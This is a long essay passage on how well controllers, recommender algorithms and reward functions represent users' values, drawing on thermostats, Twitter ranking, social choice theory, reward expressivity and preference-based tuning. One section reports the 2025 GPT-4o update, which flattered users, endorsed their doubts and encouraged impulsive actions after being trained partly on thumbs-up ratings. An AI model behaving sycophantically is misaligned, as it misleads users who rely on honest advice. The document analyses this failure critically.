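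The two override rates aren't directly comparable, because Blonz and colleagues counted only the times people turned the temperature down during weekday peak hours. Still, the Californians had volunteered for the thermostat and then overrode its schedule more than once a day. Users could program the schedule themselves, so some were overriding their own earlier decision. An observer would have to decide whether the schedule or the override revealed their preference.

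For *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues followed 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California over nine years. They classed 63.4% of the households as "Passive Default", meaning that they used only the factory schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in temperature between them. These households' temperature settings did not drift from year to year and showed no detectable response even to the pandemic in 2020. Most of these households seem to have set the thermostat once and forgotten about it.

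Not everyone who keeps a factory schedule is a passive user, though. Another 3.2% kept the same three schedules but carefully chose their own temperatures, letting the house cool in winter to about 60°F at night and 58°F when they were out. Nobody could tell these households from the passive ones by the schedule names alone.

Overrides are hard to interpret too. A researcher interviewed in ASHRAE's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* had hoped to predict them from the conditions in which each household intervened, but most thermostats recorded few overrides, and the conditions varied surprisingly widely.

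### Engagement and approval

Social media companies rely on something like the acceptance premise. Their ranking algorithms are controllers that predict which posts a user will like, share or linger over, and show her more of those. The designers treat her engagement as a sign that she wants to see such posts.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

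Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Users could easily refuse the algorithm by switching to the chronological feed. They may even have been right to accept it, since they rated the feed as a whole slightly better. But their acceptance doesn't show that they approved of how it chose political tweets. Similarly, a car's owner accepts its braking, lane changes and speed together, and may dislike one of them.

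Stated preferences have their own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by stated preference, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Each user's pool of about twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from the other side, so a larger pool might give a different result.

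*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 readers of personalised news with what they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but their overall mix of clicks matched those interests only moderately. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the average difference was 0.58. People seem able to name their main interest, but their reading varies more than a short list of interests can express.

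The second study shows how much the size of the gap depends on the method. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category at most one coin. Instinctive scrolling measures impulse and dividing coins encourages reflection, so the design makes a gap likely. The scrolling may still be a fair imitation of how people use their phones.

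Users' approval once helped to make the chatbot ChatGPT worse. On 25 April 2025 its maker, OpenAI, finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

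Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

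This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own failure, and it gives no figures for how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. User feedback also helped lead OpenAI to withdraw the update, so users' judgement had some value. But a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked a reply when she read it, and she may not yet have known whether the advice was good. Even accurate ratings would not have produced a model that suited everyone. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

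### When the controller changes what people want

So far we have assumed that the user's values stay fixed while she decides. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this assumption is unrealistic because people form many of their preferences by using things, including the systems that are supposed to satisfy those preferences.

Suppose the passenger whose ideal gain is 1 buys the car with k = 3. At first it is too harsh for her. After a year, she is used to brisk corrections and irritated by slow ones. Her ideal gain has risen to 3, so she now approves of the car completely. If she had bought a car with k = 1, she would have approved of it just as much, because her tastes would not have changed. Her approval after a year therefore can't show which car she should have bought.

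Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their experiment. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm also shapes the chronological feed that the researchers used for comparison.

Kanwal and Tran describe a mathematical framework by Carroll and colleagues in which a person's reward function is part of the state of the world, so a controller's actions can change it. Different training methods then favour the preferences she has at different times. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences she had at the start, learning from her later ratings favours those she has after using the system, and ranking by engagement favours whatever she wants right now.

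Carroll and colleagues also propose the cautious rule that a controller should do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person might come to have. Suppose that inaction, for the passenger, means keeping her old car. If that car had k = 0.2, the new one with k = 3 satisfies the rule, because it is better by both her original and her later tastes. If the old car had k = 1, no other gain satisfies the rule, because any change is worse by her original tastes. Inaction always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran object that in practice following it would often mean doing nothing.

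Kanwal and Tran prefer to allow influence within limits. One condition is that the person endorses the whole course of events when she looks back at the end. The passenger would meet this condition too, since she judges the year by tastes she acquired during it. They therefore add other conditions, including limits on manipulation. Their framework is a theoretical sketch that they have not tested on people.

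People's preferences can change for good reasons. Someone who finds an exoskeleton's strong push uncomfortable on the first day may like it a month later because she has learned to walk with it. A researcher could test whether familiarity alone explains people's preferences by having them use two controllers for a month each, with half starting on each one. If nearly everyone ended up preferring the same controller, familiarity would be a poor explanation. If they preferred whichever they had used last, their approval would be weak evidence that either controller fits their values.

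Taking a system away can also give evidence about whether it fits its users' values. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people randomly chosen to lose access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Until then, they had accepted Facebook's feed whenever they opened it. But they also followed the news less, and someone who thinks citizens should stay informed could be happier without Facebook and still decide to go back.

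## Can the ethics of one person, or of many, be written as a loss?

A user's regret is defined only if she has a loss. She has one if some loss function ranks the options as she does, even if she has no formula in mind.

### What a loss requires of a person

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a loss exists. They imagined a person choosing between gambles, for example between routes that might take 20 minutes or an hour. Her preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

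- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

If she satisfies all four, we can assign every outcome a loss so that she always prefers the gamble with the lower expected loss. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that these numbers get their meaning only from her preferences. We can change the zero and the unit of the losses and still represent the same preferences, so a loss of 4.3 means nothing by itself.

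The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up poorer, with the option she started with. Completeness and continuity are harder to defend this way.

Even a person who satisfies every axiom may not have the kind of loss Bontempi looks for. The theorem gives each outcome one number, but it doesn't guarantee that this number is a weighted sum of delay, discomfort and risk.

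### Rules recast as losses

Some philosophers argue that any plausible set of moral rules can be written as a ranking of outcomes, although many people think of ethics as rules and not as something to minimise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes their method, versions of which James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have defended. If a theory forbids breaking promises, these philosophers count a broken promise as a bad part of the outcome. In general, they rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative.

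Rules that restrict the means are harder to write as a loss. Suppose a robotaxi could stop two other cars from running a red light by running one itself and blocking the junction. A loss that counts every violation favours this, because one is fewer than two. Someone who thinks the taxi should obey the light anyway treats the rule as what Robert Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on what the taxi may do rather than a total to reduce. The recipe can match her verdict by counting only the taxi's own violations. But she may also object to the taxi committing one violation today to avoid two of its own tomorrow. If so, the loss has to count only today's violations.

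The philosopher Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that the recipe works only for theories that meet three conditions. They must give everyone the same aim. They must leave at least one permitted option in every situation. And if they permit x and forbid y in one situation, they must never permit y where x is also available.

That last requirement excludes satisficers, such as a car buyer who accepts any car that is good enough. Brown imagines a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the highest well-being available. If the options have well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the theory permits the 100 and forbids the 80. If a 60 replaces the 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the theory permits both. No fixed loss fits both cases, because it would have to be lower for the 100 than for the 80 in the first case and equal for the two in the second.

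The requirement of a common aim is no obstacle to writing a loss for one user, since no one else has to share it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier considers theories that sometimes forbid every option implausible. Other defenders of the recipe would allow a ranking that runs in a circle, but this doesn't help an engineer, because a loss gives each option a number, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle.

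Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, objects that the recipe gives up what made consequentialism attractive, an outcome-based view of action that does not distinguish killing from letting die. The objection matters less to someone who only wants a machine to behave correctly. Seth Lazar, for example, recasts his own non-consequentialist theory only to apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain.

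Even if the recipe worked for every user, it wouldn't show that a user's car serves her values. The recipe starts from her verdicts and builds a loss to fit them, just as (u + k·x)² fits any rule u = −k·x. It would show that each user has some loss, but not that all users have the same one or that the designer used it. The passenger with q/r = 1, for example, has a loss, but her car minimises a different one.

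### Incomparable options and absolute priorities

A driver may think that neither a quick trip on the motorway nor a slow drive along the coast is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal for her, saving one more minute on the motorway would make it the better option, yet often it doesn't. Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurable values. Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable but "on a par", which is different from being equal. A single loss can't represent either view, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is lower.

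A sceptic can answer that the driver doesn't know which trip she prefers, or that "better" is vague. Her behaviour may not settle this. Brown notes that we can't always tell from the options a theory permits whether they are equal or incomparable under that theory. One could represent the driver by a set of losses and call one trip better than another only if it is better under every loss in the set. But the car has to take one of the roads, and whoever writes its loss makes a choice that she had left open.

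Other people do compare everything, but give one criterion absolute priority. For example, they want the safest option and look at travel time only to break ties. This priority is easy to write as a loss when the quantities are whole numbers. If every trip takes less than 10,000 seconds, then 10,000 times the number of injuries plus the number of seconds ranks the options correctly.

*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out that this fails when the costs vary continuously, as a probability of injury does. Each probability would need its own separate range of losses to make room for the different travel times. Each range would then contain a fraction of two whole numbers that no other range contains. But there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there can't be a range for every probability.

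Absolute priority also violates the continuity axiom, because no amount of time saved can compensate for even the smallest added risk. An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes representing an absolute ban on lying by assigning infinite disvalue to one's own lies. If a designer assigned an infinite loss to fatal accidents, every trip that might cause one would have an infinite expected loss, and the car would treat a one in ten chance of a fatal accident the same as a one in a billion chance.

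Few people can give safety absolute priority, since it would keep them from ever getting into a car. Someone who puts safety first may mean that the risk must stay below a certain level, and that other things count once it does.

### A compromise that no weighting selects

Suppose a passenger can choose between three controllers, whose losses for delay and discomfort are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). She might well choose the third. If delay has weight w and discomfort 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10·(1 − w), 10·w and 6. Whatever w is, one of the first two sums is 5 or less, so no weighting selects (6, 6). It lies in the kind of dent in the border that Boyd and Barratt describe.

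Minimising the larger of the two losses does select (6, 6), because the larger losses are 10, 10 and 6. So does minimising the sum of their squares, which is 100, 100 and 72. The passenger's choice can therefore be written as a loss, but not as a weighted sum of these two criteria. An observer who looked for her weights, as Bontempi proposes, would find none and might wrongly conclude that she had chosen badly. However, minimising the larger loss ranks (6, 6) and (6, 0) equally, so it needs a further rule to choose between them.

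### A criterion or a limit?

A designer can include cyclists' safety in the loss or impose it as a limit. Suppose a car passes a cyclist at a distance of m metres. Each metre adds c seconds of delay, and the designer considers the danger as bad as a delay of 4/m seconds. The loss is c·m + 4/m, which is smallest when m = 2/√c. Alternatively, the designer can require at least 1.5 metres and minimise only the delay.

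| | Quiet road (c = 1) | Busy road (c = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger as a criterion | 2 m | 0.5 m |
| Limit of 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Both | 2 m | 1.5 m |

If safety is one criterion weighed against others, the car gives the cyclist extra room when this barely worsens the other criteria, but gives up that room when keeping it would worsen them a lot. A fixed minimum distance protects her on the busy road, but then the car never leaves more than the minimum.

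Laufer and colleagues describe the same choice in public transport. A city can hire private companies, which maximise profit while providing an agreed level of service to poor neighbourhoods. Or it can run the service itself and maximise access within a budget. Access and money matter in both arrangements, but residents could end up with very different bus services.

Sileno and Zurek treat norms as limits and values as objectives. They note that each can be expressed as the other, but that something is lost. For example, a designer could turn a value into a norm by forbidding every action except the one that scores best, but the controller could not then revise its choice as it observed the results.

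Norms can also conflict so that no action satisfies them all. On a narrow road, a car might have to give a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, stay out of the oncoming lane and avoid holding up the ambulance behind it. Sileno and Zurek would use values to decide which norm to set aside in each situation.

Pavlasek, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints*, instead rank the limits in advance. They call a controller blameless if it satisfies the strictest achievable set of limits. Their controller then takes the blameless course of action with the lowest loss.

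Pavlasek and colleagues simulated a spacecraft with 12 seconds of power left, 100 metres up and 130 metres to the side of its target. Five nested sets of limits restricted where it could land and how fast it could be moving sideways. The craft could no longer meet the two strictest sets, and the blameless controller met the third. They also tried an ordinary weighted loss that aimed for the ideal landing. With a light weight on the landing, the craft met only the fourth set. With a heavy weight, it touched down too fast for any of the five. Another weighting might work, but an engineer would have to find it without knowing how much power would be left.

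Pavlasek and colleagues also argue that for some missions, no single continuous loss can both respect the priorities and find the best landing point. Suppose scientists want to land exactly on the edge of the safe zone. The craft might have to choose between any point inside the zone and any point outside it, so every point inside needs a lower loss than every point outside. A continuous loss can't jump at the edge, so its value there is at least as high as anywhere inside, but the edge should have the lowest loss because the scientists prefer it.

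This argument assumes that the same loss must work for any set of points the craft can still reach. If an engineer knows exactly which points those are, the distance from the best of them is a continuous loss that would work. But she has to solve the problem to find that best point before she can write the loss down. The method of Pavlasek and colleagues avoids this by solving two problems in turn, first finding the strictest achievable limits and then minimising the loss within them.

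### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

Designers who train machines by reinforcement learning usually give a reward at every step based only on the current situation and action, which is called a Markov reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be expressed by any such reward. One example is crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

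Another of their examples, adapted here, shows why. A car passes two crossings on every trip, with pedestrians waiting at both, and its passenger thinks it fair to give way at exactly one. Let a and b be the rewards for giving way and driving on at one crossing, and c and d the corresponding rewards at the other. The two acceptable trips earn a + d and b + c, while the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs have the same total, a + b + c + d, so the acceptable trips can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

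The designer can solve this by having the car record what it did at the earlier crossing and basing the reward on that as well. The passenger's idea of fairness can therefore be written as a loss over the whole trajectory. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on entire histories are practical in general, because the number of possible histories grows quickly.

They also found an efficient way to construct a suitable reward for a task or establish that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, and under nearly every condition they tested, some tasks had no suitable reward. The problem therefore also arises in tasks that nobody contrived to produce it, although people's real wishes are hardly random. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which matters for the car that moves from Arizona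 to Naples.

As Abel and Ho explain, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences between policies. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which roughly requires that the difference in value between two futures shrinks by a fixed factor when both come a step later.

Tasks that require random choice are also a problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors equally often. If the equal mixture is optimal, so is always playing rock. Yet a person with a limit to respect may need to choose at random, since the best policy under a constraint can be random, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes. For instance, a car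 that must keep its average noise below some level might do best to take the fast, noisy road on half its trips, chosen at random.

### A passenger and her neighbours

Suppose the car is now driving down a residential street. Its passenger wants it to go at 50 km/h, and three neighbours want it to go at 20 km/h. If each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual speed and the speed they want, the sum of the four losses is smallest at 27.5 km/h, the average of the four preferred speeds.

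In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding losses in this way. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, satisfy the four axioms, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. These assumptions imply that society's loss is a weighted sum of the individual losses.

Because of the last assumption, society's expected loss from a gamble depends only on the expected loss it gives each person. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two gambles gives each person, and society, an expected loss halfway between those of the two gambles. So whenever the individual losses move halfway from one set of values to another, society's loss must also move halfway. A formula that has this property for every mixture is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant.

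Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying the passenger's loss by nine changes none of her choices, because the unit is arbitrary, but it raises the best speed for the group from 27.5 to 42.5 km/h. Somebody has to judge how much a slow trip bothers her compared with how much a fast car bothers a neighbour, and her own choices between gambles don't provide that comparison. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, but the passenger and the neighbours may disagree about them, for example if she believes that 50 km/h is safe and they don't.

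The three controllers from before show the appeal of Harsanyi's view. If (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) are the losses of a passenger and a neighbour, a coin toss between the first two controllers gives each person an expected loss of 5, so both would prefer it to a certain loss of 6. A designer who insists on (6, 6) overrides what both of them want, but she ensures that neither has a loss of 10.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's account of society's preferences leaves out fairness. With equal weights, the toss and giving the passenger her way both have an expected total of 10, but many people would consider the toss fairer. As with rock, paper and scissors, no loss that depends only on the final outcome can make the toss better than both of its possible results.

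Amartya Sen disputed Harsanyi's claim that the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total well-being. The numbers in the theorem come from people's choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason why they should measure well-being. Suppose two people are cautious, and each chooses the gamble with the highest expected square root of well-being. The square roots add up to 14.1 if each person has a well-being of 50, but to only 10 if one has 100 and the other has nothing. Maximising this sum therefore favours equality, and is not the same as maximising total well-being. Sen's objection doesn't affect Harsanyi's mathematics, but it means that a designer can't cite the theorem to justify adding up measurements of everyone's comfort.

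A designer might prefer to avoid comparing people's losses and use only their rankings of the options. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group; the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two; and no one person always gets her way.

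Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose the car can drive fast down the street, drive slowly down it, or take a detour past someone else's house.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Fast | Detour | Slow |
| Neighbour on the street | Detour | Slow | Fast |
| Neighbour on the detour | Slow | Fast | Detour |

Two of the three people prefer fast to the detour, two prefer the detour to slow, and two prefer slow to fast. So whichever option the car takes, a majority would prefer another.

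Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every set of rankings, but real disputes are often simpler. If the only question is speed, and each person likes a speed less the further it is from their ideal, majority votes between speeds don't go in a circle. If three people's ideals are 20, 30 and 50 km/h, a majority prefers 30 to any other speed. A designer can also avoid Arrow's result by comparing how strongly people feel, as Harsanyi's weighted sum does, but then she has to defend the comparison.

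### What people want from other people's cars

The conflict between passengers and everyone else also exists within individual people. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked US residents about whom a self-driving car should harm when harm is unavoidable. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

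But people didn't want to buy the car they thought most moral. When 259 survey participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Most people also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to minimise casualties. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of cars that have fewer accidents overall.

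The participants earned 25 cents each for answering questions about imaginary accidents whose outcomes were certain, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would pay for a real car. Bonnefon and colleagues also thought attitudes might change. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that the moral judgement, at least, recurred in a 2023 study by Joo and Kim, whose participants also rated casualty-minimising cars as more ethical than cars that put their passengers first.

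These results make it unclear which loss represents the user's values. A designer who relied on the user's moral judgement would count every life equally, while one who relied on her purchases would give extra weight to her family. The user may not be confused, because each buyer, like Sen's prisoners, may do better by protecting herself whatever the others do, although everyone might be safer if none of them did.

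### Boston's school timetable

In December 2017, Boston's public schools published a timetable based on an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One aim was to let teenagers sleep longer. The share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27% to more than 94%, according to the Associated Press (2017). GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports that officials said they had to start school earlier for younger children to control transport costs.

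The plan gave new times to 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a family with a three-year-old at one of them, the Henderson School, where the opening bell would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15. Parents protested that younger children would also finish earlier, so families would have to pay for more after-school care. The district abandoned the new times about two weeks after publishing them. According to GBH, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, wrote that the changes had disrupted family schedules more "than we intended".

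Part of the problem was missing criteria. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* notes that the proposal didn't consider whether parents could get to work on time or manage several children's schedules. The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people. But The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) argues that the district hadn't explained how the changes would affect students' schedules or let families experiment with the model. Parents could sincerely support later start times for teenagers and still reject the timetable once they saw when their own school would start.

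Adding those criteria would not have removed the conflict. As long as the cost limit stayed in place, more sleep for teenagers meant earlier mornings for younger children, and someone had to weigh one against the other. The protests are a poor guide to the right weights, because the parents who stood to lose had more reason to turn up than the teenagers who stood to gain an hour's sleep. The old timetable was not neutral either. WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* reports that when Chang cancelled the plan, he said the existing start times still contained "institutional inequities".

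The district did keep using the algorithm to plan bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* credits it with cutting the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. MuckRock reports that the district estimated the savings at $3 million to $5 million.

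## What narrows the gap, and how well does it work?

Boston's families learned how the timetable algorithm's objective would affect them only when the district published the result. A designer can look for such problems earlier by asking people to rank a few possible outcomes and checking whether the loss function ranks them the same way.

### Checking the loss before optimising it

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer works out which trajectory in each pair earns more reward. Let P be the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward treats as equal, and Y those that only the person does. The coefficient is

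(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

It equals 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a person ranks three car trips, with arriving best, staying parked second and crashing halfway worst. A reward of one point per metre with almost no penalty for crashing ranks the crash above staying parked. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested did the same. The reward's ranking matches the person's on two pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is 1/3. If the designer raises the penalty until crashing and staying parked both score 0, two pairs match, none differ and the reward ties one (P = 2, Q = 0, X = 1), so the coefficient rises to 2/√6, or 0.82. A larger penalty raises it to 1.

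Whether a reward gets a perfect coefficient depends on which trajectories people compare. A reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing ranks all three outcomes correctly. Muslimani and colleagues add a fourth option, a car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. Its expected reward is 4, higher than the 0 for staying parked, though a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward now ranks one of the six pairs wrongly, and the coefficient falls to 0.67. A disagreement about two equally safe routes would lower it by the same amount, because every pair counts equally.

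Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. In a small grid world, an agent had to find food and water. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficients and 93% of the time with them. The researchers report a relative improvement of 41%.

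The researchers judged the agents by the same measure that produced the "expert's" ranking. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps designers convey an already defined goal, which is easier than capturing what a passenger values.

Writing a reward is also harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward of a simulated lunar lander. All 11 could see, pair by pair, whether their reward agreed with the expert. The only difference was that six also saw the coefficient, a running total of that agreement. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for those six and 20% of the time for the other five, though the groups were small and the results varied widely. The six still adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The researchers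 then had a computer learn the weights from the comparisons instead.

A designer can tell from a low coefficient that something is wrong with the reward, but not which criterion is missing. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have the designer start by listing the objectives of a task and repeatedly asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding construction, for example, both matter because they save time. The designer then finds something measurable for each deeper objective, such as trip duration, and drops redundant measurements. This step can go wrong too. Their suggested measure for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk, would also penalise an emergency stop that prevents a collision.

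In the last step, the designer fits the weights by asking a person to choose between invented trips. Each question cuts the range of possible weights roughly in half. Suppose a passenger thinks one hard brake is as bad as a delay of three and a half minutes, and the designer knows only that the figure is between 0 and 16 minutes. He asks whether she would accept a hard brake to save eight minutes, then four, two and three. She answers yes, yes, no and no, so the figure is between three and four minutes. After ten questions, he would know it to within a second.

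But if she gets the first answer wrong, the range becomes 8 to 16 minutes. Even if she answers every later question correctly, the estimate approaches 8 minutes. Nothing reveals the mistake, because all the later questions are about the wrong half of the original range. Shi and Knox present the absence of contradictions as a strength of their method, but here a contradiction would have exposed the mistake. Their paper covers process and theory, so it doesn't show how often people make such mistakes.

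### Letting the user compare results

A person can also judge the machine's behaviour without written criteria. In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) used such judgements to tune model predictive controllers, which plan a short way ahead, carry out the first step of the plan and then plan again.

The computer first runs the machine with several random settings, and the person compares the results in pairs. It then approximates her loss with a smooth function that gives the preferred setting in each pair the lower value. The fit allows for some inconsistency in her choices. Next, the computer picks a new setting where this function is low, with a bonus for settings unlike those it has already tried. Without the bonus, it could settle too early on a mediocre setting. She compares the new result with the best one so far, the computer updates the function, and the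 cycle repeats.

The passenger whose ideal gain is 1 prefers k = 3 to both k = 0.3 and k = 6, but prefers k = 1.2 to k = 3. If her loss were known to be a weighted sum of squared error and squared acceleration, these three answers would already place her ideal gain between 0.95 and 1.9. Zhu and colleagues' method assumes much less about the loss, so it needs more comparisons.

The researchers allowed 50 simulated runs for each of two problems. In a chemical reactor, the tuned controller did about as well as one that optimised a hand-written score, which had taken several attempts to write. In the other problem, a car had to keep its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. The tuned controller drove satisfactorily, whereas the researchers never managed to write a score that worked. However, Zhu was the only judge, and she followed engineering guidelines, such as checking whether the controller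 could finish its calculations in time. The experiment shows that an engineer can tune a controller without writing down her own loss, but a passenger would judge the controller by different criteria.

Fifty test drives are also a lot to ask of a passenger, especially as some will be unpleasant. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) reduced the number by starting from recordings of how a range of people drive. They tuned five weights, on acceleration, braking, cornering and two kinds of jerk. Before the simulated passenger had made any comparisons, their method had found settings as good as those ordinary preference-based tuning reached after 20 to 30 drives.

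The simulated passenger preferred driving that most resembled one particular driver's. But Basu and colleagues found that real passengers often don't want to be driven the way they drive. An initial estimate of passengers' preferences based on how people drive could therefore be wrong.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Drive My Way*. They recorded 30 people driving in a simulator and used data from 25 of them to train a car to match its driving style to a person's written profile. Ten evaluators rated how closely the car's driving resembled the driver's. The average ratings for the four drivers reported, two of whom were not among the 25, were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. These are good results for imitation, but the evaluators did not rate whether the drivers would enjoy the ride.

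The car also takes spoken-style instructions such as "I'm late for work". A language model proposes how each instruction should change the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts review the proposal. Aggressive instructions also let the car get closer to a collision before it loses points. The car completed 67% of test routes successfully under aggressive instructions and 72% under conservative ones. A passenger in a hurry might accept the lower success rate, but other road users share the risk.

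In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the user a slider from cautious to aggressive. To save the cost of asking people, they trained it on comparisons made by a formula that counts speed, throttle, closeness to other vehicles and departure from the lane as aggressive. The user therefore chooses among positions whose meaning the designers have decided.

Some newer methods let people shape the whole objective. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) and *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), the controller minimises a loss learned from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. This loss can capture preferences that a short list of weights cannot. It also brings back the danger that a flexible learned loss matches people's preferences on almost all trajectories but is lowest on a terrible one.

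Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, kept a short list of weights on speed, smoothness and motion sickness. Their car would read the passenger's emotions and treat the trip with the higher average emotion score as the one she preferred. They tested this on three simulated passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The learned weights improved the average emotion score in seven of the nine cases.

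The method had trouble with preferences that change abruptly at a threshold. One simulated passenger enjoys speed as long as her sickness stays below 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, but her score for the trip drops by at least 1,000 points for every quarter of a second above that. A single quarter of a second above 1 puts a one-minute trip below every trip on which she stays well. She needs a limit on sickness instead of a weighted sum, in which enough extra speed can make up for a little sickness.

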